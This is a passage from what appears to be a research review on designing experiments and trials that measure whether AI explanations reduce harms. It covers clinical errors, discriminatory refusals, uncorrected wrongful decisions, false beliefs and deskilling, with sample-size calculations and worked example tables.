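An explanation written for another patient can serve as a further control. If people accept advice equally often whether the explanation is for the right patient or another one, they are probably not using its content. But a mismatched explanation may make people suspicious, so it can't replace an empty explanation. Researchers should use either kind only with simulated or past cases, where it can't mislead anyone treating a patient.

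A hospital that can run only two groups should compare advice alone with advice and a real explanation. A third group without AI is worth adding if the hospital has not yet decided whether to use the AI. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, used these three groups in an experiment with 4,302 people, who classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal. This design separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice, but it can't show whether the explanation's effect comes from what it says or simply from its being there.

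### Choosing the cases and the participants

Researchers who want to study wrong advice often show participants more of it than the AI would give in practice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) chose reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong, although it could tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 86 per cent accuracy. This gives more information per participant, but people who notice frequent mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

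The AI's error rate also affects the result, even if people's behaviour stays the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. With written explanations, people accepted right advice more often (74.6 per cent against 69.9) and rejected wrong advice slightly less often (37.7 per cent against 40.0), so accuracy rose by about 3 points. The same behaviour would have raised it by 4 points if the AI had been wrong 10 per cent of the time, and by only 1 point if it had been wrong half the time. A study with an unrealistic error rate should report results for right and wrong advice separately, so that readers can recalculate overall accuracy for other error rates.

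The hospital's wrong cases should be mistakes its own AI has made, with the explanations it gave, because invented mistakes tend to be too easy to spot. The hospital can collect real ones in a silent run, in which the AI processes current cases but nobody treating the patients sees its advice. It should then sample at random from those mistakes, perhaps adding extra cases of the most dangerous kind, and have specialists grade how much harm each would do if a clinician accepted it.

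A study that measures harm also needs to include many different AI mistakes. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the difficulty of individual car listings accounted for far more of the variation in accuracy than differences between people did. Only 16 of the 64 listings in the pool had wrong advice, so everything the study found about rejecting wrong advice depends on those 16. Recruiting another thousand participants would not have shown whether the result holds for other mistakes.

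Participants should be people who make the kind of decision being studied as part of their work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used novices. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants judged the reviews correctly only about 55 per cent of the time before they saw advice, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. The same explanations might have helped professional fraud investigators more, or given them no new information.

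Professionals are harder to recruit, and a small sample can easily reflect a few people's habits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated every study with fewer than 10 clinicians at high risk of bias.

### Fixing the outcome in advance

Researchers who measure ten outcomes can usually find one that improved. Before the study begins, the hospital should therefore publish its main outcome, planned analysis and rules for excluding data. If the harm is untreated heart failure after a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia, the main outcome might be how often clinicians accept that wrong diagnosis.

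A study can register an outcome that does not fit the harm. Mishra and colleagues registered the share of correct final decisions, which they called appropriate reliance. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16 per cent, but the improvement came from people accepting more right advice, and Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Their test was also one-sided, so it could detect only an improvement. A study of harm needs a two-sided test because explanations may make decisions worse.

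Exclusions can hide harm too. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) excluded chess puzzle attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This left 208 of 371 attempts in the test. Such rules may remove people who weren't trying, but in a hospital study they would also remove clinicians whom the explanation had confused or delayed. The main analysis should include every participant in the group they were assigned to.

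### Measuring acceptance and rejection

The two basic measures are the share of wrong advice that people accept and the share of right advice that they reject. Both matter because the net-harm formula weighs one kind of mistake against the other, but neither measures whether the AI changed anyone's mind.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore record each person's answer before and after the advice, and calculate two rates:

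- **Switching rate:** of the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the final answer was right.
- **Keeping rate:** of the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the final answer was right.

They call these "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". The next table works through an invented example with 1,000 yes-or-no decisions.

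| First answer | Advice | Cases | Right in the end, advice alone | Right in the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 650 | 650 | 650 |
| Wrong | Right | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 42 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 | 0 |

| Measure | Advice alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.2% | 83.0% |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 100 cases) | 58% | 70% |
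| Right advice rejected (of 900 cases) | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| Switching rate (of 250 cases) | 40% | 60% |
| Keeping rate (of 60 cases) | 70% | 50% |

The explanation made people more accurate but also led them to abandon 12 more right answers. It reduced harm only if those 12 mistakes did less harm than the 50 it prevented would have done. With advice alone, people accepted wrong advice 58 times, but in 40 of those cases they had already given the same wrong answer. Schemmer and colleagues' rates leave out these 40 cases because the advice only confirmed the first answer. Patients in these cases could still be harmed, so the hospital should report the basic measures as well.

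Simpler measures can mislead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the share of all decisions that match the AI's advice and the share of initial disagreements in which people switch to it. In the example, the explanation would raise the first from 81 to 87 per cent and the second from 38 to 58 per cent, but neither figure shows whether the advice people followed was correct.

Real explanations can move the two rates in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples had a higher switching rate than those who saw feature attributions, but a lower keeping rate than those who saw no explanation. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, highlighting influential words raised the switching rate from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, while the keeping rate fell from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent. Because the fall was not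 statistically significant, they conclude that people did not simply follow the AI more often. But their figures are compatible with anything from a 10-point fall to a 5-point rise, so the explanations could have lowered the keeping rate by as much as they raised the switching rate.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also uses people's first answers to calculate how well they could do at best by combining their own judgement with the AI's. In the example, the AI is right in 250 of the 310 disagreements. Someone who knew only the two answers would do best by always following the AI, which would give 90 per cent accuracy. To do better, people need information about which advice is wrong, and the explanation would have to supply it or help them find it.

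Asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's advice is also a cognitive forcing function, so it may change the result. If the hospital's software will show the advice immediately, the study should do the same. Researchers can then use the no-AI group's results on the same cases to estimate what people would have answered alone. This gives an average for each case, but not the number of individuals who changed their minds.

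### Trust, satisfaction and self-reported understanding

A questionnaire is easier than finding out which decisions were right, but it measures people's trust in the system instead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. A clinician with no time to examine the scan may follow advice from a system they distrust, and one who trusts a system in general may still reject its advice about one patient. Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the advice was right when the clinician followed it.

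In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, explanations changed how often people switched to correct advice but not how much they trusted the AI. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them. Sun found that people who said they relied on an AI more followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only 18 per cent of the variation in how often they did so.

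It is also unclear whether more or less trust counts as an improvement. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* notes that clinicians sometimes trusted an AI less after seeing it explain incorrect advice. That drop in trust is desirable if it makes them less likely to accept the incorrect advice, but a hospital that measured success by trust would count it as a failure.

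Shymanski and colleagues tested satisfaction and self-reported understanding more directly. People practised chess puzzles while an AI recommended moves, then solved more puzzles alone. One group received no explanations, one received empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", and one received informative ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of satisfaction or of how well the explanations explained the moves. On the puzzles they solved alone, people who had seen informative explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen empty ones, but not significantly higher than those who had seen none. The ratings did not reflect the difference between informative and empty explanations, though the size of that difference is uncertain because of the exclusions.

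The hospital should measure understanding with a task, such as asking clinicians to predict the AI's output for a new X-ray. Questionnaires can still help explain a result, for example by showing that clinicians found the written explanations too long.

### Working out the sample size

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a fall in acceptance of wrong advice from 70 to 60 per cent. By convention, researchers often accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and want an 80 per cent chance, called the power, of detecting a difference that exists. The number of decisions needed in each group is then

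*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The figure 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.7 and 0.6, *n* is about 353. Only decisions about wrong advice count towards this total, so an AI with a 10 per cent error rate would have to advise on 3,530 cases per group.

The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but one clinician's decisions tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance from 0 (none) to 1 (identical decisions). If each clinician makes *m* decisions about wrong advice, the hospital has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The table uses a ρ of 0.05.

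| Cases per person | Wrong-advice decisions per person | Wrong-advice decisions per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 20 | 2 | 371 | 186 |
| 50 | 5 | 424 | 85 |
| 100 | 10 | 512 | 52 |
| 200 | 20 | 688 | 35 |

Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study took 43 seconds per X-ray when they had both types of explanation. At that rate, 100 cases would take each of the 52 clinicians a little over an hour. The hospital should estimate ρ from a pilot study, because a different value would change these numbers. It should also allow for differences between cases, which the table leaves out.

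A study of this size could still miss an important harm. In the invented results for the four groups, the explanation also raised rejection of right advice from 5 to 7 per cent, enough to lower accuracy. With 90 right-advice decisions per person and the same ρ, detecting that rise would take about 134 people per group. With only 52 per group, the hospital would probably detect the fall in acceptance of wrong advice but find no significant change in rejection of right advice. It should choose the group size for whichever of the two outcomes needs more people.

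Many published experiments are too small to settle the question. Mishra and colleagues recorded 480 decisions with wrong advice and an explanation, and 480 with wrong advice and no explanation. Even if all of these decisions had been independent, the experiment would probably have detected only a difference of at least about nine percentage points, so it does not rule out a smaller change in either direction. Small studies are also one reason to read pooled results cautiously. Another is that Haag found that studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits.

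### Why studies measure substitutes for harm

Injuries are much rarer than mistakes. By the same formula, detecting a reduction in injuries from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent of patients would take about 10,800 cases per group, before any allowance for clustering. An explanation may not achieve even that reduction. If the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and one in five accepted pieces of wrong advice injures a patient, reducing acceptance of wrong advice from 70 to 60 per cent would prevent one mistake per 100 patients and reduce injuries only from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent. Detecting this would take about 73,000 cases per group. To reduce injuries to 1.5 per cent, the explanation would have to reduce acceptance to 45 per cent.

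Researchers therefore measure a substitute outcome, such as acceptance of wrong advice, and assume that harm will change with it. This assumption can be wrong even when the substitute outcome does cause harm. Suppose that 90 of 100 mistakes by the AI are minor and 10 are dangerous, and that clinicians who see no explanation accept 70 per cent of each kind.

| | Advice alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
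| Minor mistakes accepted (of 90) | 63 | 52.2 |
| Dangerous mistakes accepted (of 10) | 7 | 7.8 |
| All mistakes accepted (of 100) | 70 | 60 |

The substitute measure improves by 10 points, but the number of dangerous mistakes that clinicians accept rises by 11 per cent. This could happen if the explanation exposed obvious errors but made subtle ones look well founded.

To justify measuring acceptance of wrong advice as a substitute for injuries, the hospital should first check past records to see whether patients whose clinicians accepted wrong advice suffered more injuries than similar patients whose clinicians rejected it. It then needs evidence that reducing acceptance of wrong advice reduces injuries, ideally from several trials that measured both. The correlation in past records is not enough, because hurried clinicians may both accept more wrong advice and make more mistakes in treatment.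 An explanation that led them to reject the advice would not give them more time, so the treatment mistakes could continue.

The explanation must also have no important effect on harm that the substitute does not capture. For example, it might slow clinicians down, lead them to reject correct advice or prompt unnecessary scans. Measuring these effects separately makes the substitute safer to use. Evidence from one setting may not carry over to another, so a substitute that works for pneumonia in an emergency department would need a new check before use in cancer screening.

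Outcomes closer to the injury are usually more convincing. For instance, measuring the hours until each patient receives the correct treatment would show whether rejecting the AI's diagnosis led to better care. Because every patient provides a measurement, the study may also need fewer patients than one that counts injuries.

### Studies in everyday practice

A laboratory study can't reproduce the conditions of a full waiting room, so the hospital should follow a promising result with a trial in everyday practice. A silent run should come first, with the AI assessing current patients but clinicians not seeing its output. This collects the AI's mistakes and shows how often it is wrong and whether the explanations load in time, but it can't show how clinicians respond. The hospital also needs a rule for what to do if the AI detects a dangerous condition during the silent run that clinicians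 appear to have missed.

Randomising individual patients is the most efficient trial design, but each clinician would then see explanations for some patients and not for others. A clinician who learned from explanations that the AI misreads images from portable scanners would use that knowledge for every patient, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Randomising by clinician avoids this unless colleagues discuss the system or share cases. If they do, the hospital network should randomise whole sites.

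Randomising by site requires many more cases than randomising individual cases. If each site contributed 500 cases and the intraclass correlation within sites were 0.01, detecting the fall in injuries from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent would take six times as many cases, or about 130 sites per group. However many cases each site supplied, the trial would still need at least 108 sites per group.

If every site wants the explanations, the network can introduce them in stages. All sites begin with advice alone, and a few switch to explanations each month in random order. Each site then provides its own comparison, but more sites have explanations later in the study, when staff may be more used to the AI, the developer may have updated the model, or pneumonia may be more common because it is winter. Comparing each site before and after its switch would mix the effect of the explanations with these changes,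 so the analysis has to compare, within each month, sites that have switched with sites that have not.

Researchers can't plant wrong advice in real care, so they have to identify the AI's mistakes afterwards. If they rely on tests that clinicians ordered, they will find more mistakes in cases where clinicians were suspicious, and clinicians who see explanations may be suspicious more often. Independent specialists should instead review a random sample of cases, with the same share from each group, without knowing which group each case came from.

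### Finding the step that failed

If harm does not fall, the hospital needs to know which step failed. Researchers can check the software's records of opened explanations and overrides, and ask clinicians in a sample of cases what they thought was wrong. Suppose that in 100 cases of wrong advice, clinicians open the explanation 90 times, read it 70 times, notice the fault 20 times and overrule the AI 18 times. In most of the cases where they did not overrule the AI, they had read the explanation but missed the fault, so making the explanation easier to open would achieve little.

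Mediation analysis estimates how much of an explanation's effect passes through a particular step. In its simplest form,

total effect = *a* × *b* + *c*

where *a* is the effect of the explanation on the step, *b* is the effect of the step on the outcome, and *c* is the effect by all other routes. If explanations make 20 per cent more clinicians notice a fault, and noticing it makes them 50 percentage points less likely to accept the advice, this route lowers acceptance by 10 points. By the same reasoning, trust can hardly account for the rise in the switching rate in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, because explanations did not raise average trust and *a* was therefore close to zero.

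The weakness is usually *b*, the effect of noticing a fault on acceptance. Researchers randomly assign the explanation, but not who notices the fault. Skilled clinicians may notice more faults and also reject more wrong advice for other reasons. If the true effect of noticing a fault were to lower acceptance by only 20 points, its contribution would be 4 points instead of 10. The estimate is valid only if the analysis accounts for everything that affects both noticing and acceptance. Noticing must also come before the decision to accept the advice, and researchers must measure it accurately. A questionnaire after the task, such as the one Matschak and colleagues used, may fail both conditions. The simple formula also assumes that noticing a fault has the same effect with or without an explanation.

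A second experiment can avoid some of these assumptions by controlling the step directly. The hospital could give all clinicians the same explanations for simulated cases, but tell a randomly chosen half exactly where each explanation reveals a fault. If those clinicians reject wrong advice much more often than the others, the original explanations failed to make the fault noticeable. If they still accept it, the obstacle comes after noticing the fault, perhaps because they do not know what else to diagnose or need a consultant's permission to overrule the AI.

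## The evidence needed for each type of harm

Each harm involves a different event, different people and a different length of follow-up, so a hospital's trial of pneumonia advice would reveal little about whether explanations prevent discrimination or loss of skill. Some recent studies come closest to the evidence needed. They followed AI systems in everyday use and measured what happened to patients or to users' skills, but none of those described here compared advice with and without explanations.

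### Injury from a wrong clinical decision

Researchers should count injuries that happened because a clinician accepted wrong AI advice or rejected right advice. They can also count near misses, in which someone corrected the decision in time. Independent specialists should judge each case without knowing whether the clinician saw an explanation. The participants should be practising clinicians treating their own patients. Follow-up must last long enough for the injury to appear, which takes hours for an insulin overdose but may take years for a missed cancer.

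A trial in Kenya shows that such a study is feasible. According to ReachMD, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 primary care clinics to use a record system either with an AI tool called AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51 officers). The tool read the officers' notes as they typed and flagged concerns about diagnosis or treatment. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the trial as one of the first anywhere to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

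The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, according to epocrates. Reviewers who did not know which officers had used the tool judged that its users made more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group, which was not a statistically significant difference. If the groups were equal in size, these figures are compatible with a change of between a 0.4 percentage point fall and a 0.8 point rise, and the range would be wider after allowing for similarities between patients of the same officer. The tool could therefore have prevented nearly a fifth of treatment failures without the trial detecting it.

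Fourteen days is also too short for some injuries. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer named Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the tool with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. If she had sent the child home, he might still have seemed well two weeks later. A panel reviewing near misses could check her notes from before and after the alert, which would be better evidence than her recollection.

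The Kenyan trial compared alerts with no alerts. A trial of explanations would give half the officers a bare alert, such as "check this diagnosis", and the other half the same alert with reasons. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends a third group that also sees how uncertain the AI is. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, an experiment with 30 pharmacists, suggests that showing uncertainty can reduce the harm from wrong advice. When the AI gave only its answer, wrong advice to approve a misfilled medication made the pharmacists less accurate, but a display of its uncertainty protected them. A trial that added reasons and uncertainty together could not show which of them helped.

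He and colleagues compared explained with unexplained advice in their insulin study, but they scored the doses against an expert panel's choices. Their hospital has used the system since December 2022, so a similar comparison there could count episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. Other medical evidence on explanations is mixed and also measures decisions rather than patient outcomes. Of 13 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse.

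A trial would count against explanations if injuries were as common with them as without them and the result was precise enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit. A statistically non-significant difference alone, as in Kenya, would not settle the question.

### Discriminatory refusal

To measure this harm, researchers need to count the qualified people in each group who are refused in the final human decision. They also need to count the unqualified people who are approved.

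The main obstacle is finding out who was qualified. An employer can do this more easily than a lender because it can give every applicant the same work test, including those its recruiters would reject. The people marking the test should know nothing about the applicants. The test must predict job performance equally well for each group, or it will add its own bias to the study.

An employer could randomly assign recruiters to see the AI's score alone or with an explanation, and divide the applicants among them at random. The recruiters should have their usual workload and bonuses. The results should include every applicant, even those whose recruiter never opened the explanation. A hiring study could finish within weeks of the last decision, but a lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse and wait a year or two to see who repaid.

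Chan's loan experiment came close to providing this evidence because it involved real money and people who were really reluctant to read explanations, but it did not establish whether those who overrode the AI corrected the right cases. Sample size is another difficulty. If 1,000 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority and half of those 1,000 are qualified, each half of the study has only 250 qualified minority applicants. An employer might therefore have to pool its results with those of other employers.

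Explanations would fail this test if reviewers refused qualified minority applicants as often with explanations as without, or if refusals fell just as much among unqualified applicants. The study should report results separately for models that use a protected trait and models that use a proxy. Reviewers find proxies harder to notice, so a good average across both kinds of model could hide a failure on proxies.

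### A wrongful decision left uncorrected

An insurer could test how explanations affect the people it refuses by randomly assigning them one of two letters. Both letters would state the decision, how to appeal and the deadline, and include the same appeal form. The second would also give the reasons and list the facts the insurer used. If the second letter also had a simpler form, the insurer could not tell whether the form or the explanation had produced any extra appeals.

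The study has to follow everyone who received a refusal, including those who never appeal, until the last appeal is over. Independent reviewers should also assess a random sample of the refusals to estimate how many were wrong. In the invented results below, the insurer sends each letter to 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom it wrongly refused, and every reversal corrects a mistake.

| Letter | Appeals | Reversals | Success rate of appeals | Wrongful refusals left in place |
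|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 600 |
| Reasons and the facts used | 1,400 | 490 | 35% | 510 |
| Reasons written to sound final | 700 | 315 | 45% | 685 |

An insurer that judged its letters by the success rate of appeals would choose the third letter, which leaves the most mistakes uncorrected. That letter discourages people with weak cases from appealing, but also some who would have won.

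Approval for an operation may come too late to help, so researchers should also measure the days from the refusal to the remedy. They should count people who never get a remedy as still waiting instead of leaving them out of the average. If one office handles all the appeals, extra appeals from one group will lengthen the queue for both groups. Randomising whole regions, each with its own office, would avoid this.

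KFF's figures on American health insurers come from real appeals but don't compare different refusal letters. A study could compare letters that give reasons with letters that don't. The claim that explanations help would be weaker if the letters with reasons led to no more corrections per 1,000 wrongful refusals, or if the corrections came later. The same study could test recourse advice by tracking how many people later qualified.

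### False belief acquired from an AI's reasons

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a man that his mole is harmless because its colour is even. The harm to his understanding is that a month later he still believes an even colour rules out melanoma, and he may ignore another mole. A study should therefore test people weeks later, without AI, on both the original claim and new cases where the same bad reasoning would apply.

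The participants should be people who would use such a system, such as patients or students. One group would see the AI's answers alone and another the same answers with reasons. Both groups need to see right and wrong answers in realistic proportions, since reasons may also help people remember what is true. The researchers have to correct the false claims eventually, but if they did so on the first day, they could not measure the outcome they are studying. They should therefore choose claims that can do no damage in a month, such as claims about a building's style.

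Spitzer and colleagues did use buildings, but their participants finished the whole study in about 15 minutes on average, so the results don't show whether the misunderstandings lasted.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news headlines and images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21 per cent on average, but on the new items they did 15.3 per cent worse in week 4 than at the start. Their accuracy before talking to the chatbot in each session did not change significantly.

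Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that no comparison group went without AI for the same month, so the decline may have had another cause, such as boredom. The study also provides little evidence about false reasons, because the researchers had tested the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong.

Trattner proposes a better design with four groups. The first sees the AI's verdict and explanation immediately, and the second must examine the evidence and make a judgement before seeing them. The third practises without AI, and the fourth does something unrelated. All four later judge new claims without AI. Because both AI groups receive an explanation, a test of explanations would need a fifth group that sees only the verdict.

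Such a study might find that reasons improved accuracy on the day but did more harm than good later. Suppose the AI is right about 90 of 100 claims. Four weeks later, people who saw only its answers still believe 60 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. People who also saw its reasons believe 62 per cent of the right answers and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. On average, each person shown reasons then holds 1.8 more true beliefs and 2 more false ones. That result would count against explanations unless the true beliefs mattered more than the false ones.

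### Loss of skill over months of use

Performance usually falls when people lose a useful tool, but this doesn't prove that they have lost skill. If a doctor reads 70 per cent of scans correctly before getting an AI, 85 per cent with it and 70 per cent after losing it, the doctor is as skilled as before. Trattner calls this immediate drop the "tool-removal cost". To test for skill loss, a study has to compare the unaided performance of people who have used AI for months with that of similar people who worked without it over the same period.

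The best evidence from everyday work concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software points out possible polyps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, who counted the examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

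| Doctors | Detection without AI, before | Detection without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The Polish fall was statistically significant, but changes in the patients or the season could have contributed. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group and concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. Inexperienced doctors normally improve with practice, so their results could look stable even if AI slowed their progress. Two of them also performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies each in the final phase.

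By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, reports that detection without AI did not decline over three years and more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study covered one centre, and the research team included developers of the software.

None of these studies tested explanations, and detection is only an indirect measure of harm. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, doctors who find more adenomas have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, but no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces cancers or deaths.

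Experiments outside medicine disagree about whether using AI harms people's later performance without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had solved 12 fraction problems with AI then solved fewer problems alone, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm after a different task, and having used the AI slightly helped people with less education. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 logic items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But the participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker ones may have asked more often.

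In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations protect skill. They asked 628 people to choose the best exercise for fictional characters. Participants made 14 choices with or without AI, then five alone. Some saw an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice, while others saw one that compared it with the choice a person would probably have made.

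| Support during the first 14 choices | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Advice with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Advice with a comparison to the likely human choice | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the comparison than from the ordinary explanation, although both groups followed wrong advice 58 per cent of the time. So the content of an explanation can affect learning, at least within one session. No group saw advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether adding one helps people learn more. The results also can't be reliably compared with those of the no-AI group, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20 per cent only from the groups that had AI.

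Spitzer and colleagues did test advice alone, and people learned as much from it as from advice with correct explanations. Compared with an initial test, their accuracy without help rose by 13.8 percentage points after advice alone and by 13.7 after advice with explanations.

An adequate study of skill loss would randomly assign trainees to no AI, AI advice alone or AI advice with explanations for at least six months, and include experienced staff as a separate group. Every month, participants would assess past cases without AI, so that no current patient would go without its help. Because these tests also give practice, a randomly chosen part of each group should take only the final test, a month after the AI is removed. If people who had seen explanations then did no better than those who had seen advice alone, the explanations would not have protected their skill.

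### Harms too rare or diffuse for a trial

A trial can easily miss a rare but serious harm. According to epocrates, reviewers in Kenya linked no serious adverse event to the AI. When an event does not occur in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For roughly 4,850 patients, that is about one in 1,600. At that rate, a service that treated a million people a year would seriously harm about 600 of them.

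Records of real incidents cover far more use than any trial. The AIAAIC repository, a public collection of such records, is the source of the incident classification that Herrera and colleagues review. An incident record can show that a kind of harm happens. If it includes the explanation on the screen and what the person did next, it may also show which step failed. A hospital could turn such a case into a simulation and test whether other clinicians make the same mistake with and without the explanation.

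Incident records can't show how often a harm occurs unless someone also knows how often people used the system. They overrepresent dramatic and visible harms, so a fatal misdiagnosis is more likely to appear than a loan refusal that the applicant never knew was wrong. They also omit most cases where an explanation prevented harm, because a doctor who reads an explanation, rejects the wrong advice and treats the patient correctly usually has nothing to report.

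The number of reports can even change in the opposite direction to the amount of harm. Suppose a hospital has 100 incidents a year and staff report 20 per cent of them. The hospital then introduces explanations, which reduce incidents to 60. The explanations also help staff recognise what went wrong, so they now report half of incidents. Reports rise from 20 to 30 although incidents have fallen by 40 per cent. The hospital can detect this by auditing a random sample of cases that nobody reported.

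Diffuse harms may produce no incident. If an agency's staff slowly forget how to assess families without a risk score, no single decision stands out. Researchers can instead compare organisations that adopt a system at different times. In a study that Trattner cites, Strömberg and colleagues did this with 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. They estimated that AI use raised homework scores but lowered closed-book exam scores. The estimate depends on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way. To study explanations, researchers would need organisations that all use the same AI but switch the explanations on at different times, preferably in random order.

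### The minimum study for each harm

In the table, "with and without explanations" means that everyone receives the same AI advice or decision, and some people, chosen at random, also receive the reasons for it.

| Harm | Outcome to measure | Minimum adequate study |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from a wrong clinical decision | Injuries, or near misses judged by independent specialists | Trial in routine care with and without explanations, following patients until the injury would show |
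| Discriminatory refusal | Qualified people refused and unqualified people approved, by group, after human review | Trial with working recruiters or loan officers, with and without explanations, in which researchers learn the true qualifications of people refused |
| Wrongful decision left uncorrected | Share of wrongful refusals reversed, and days until the remedy | Randomised letters with and without reasons, following everyone refused and auditing a random sample |
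| False belief acquired from an AI's reasons | Accuracy on the original claims and on new ones, without AI | Randomised comparison of answers with and without reasons, including wrong answers, with a test at least four weeks later |
| Loss of skill | Unaided accuracy after the AI is removed | At least six months of randomised use with no AI, advice alone or explained advice, with a test a month after removal |
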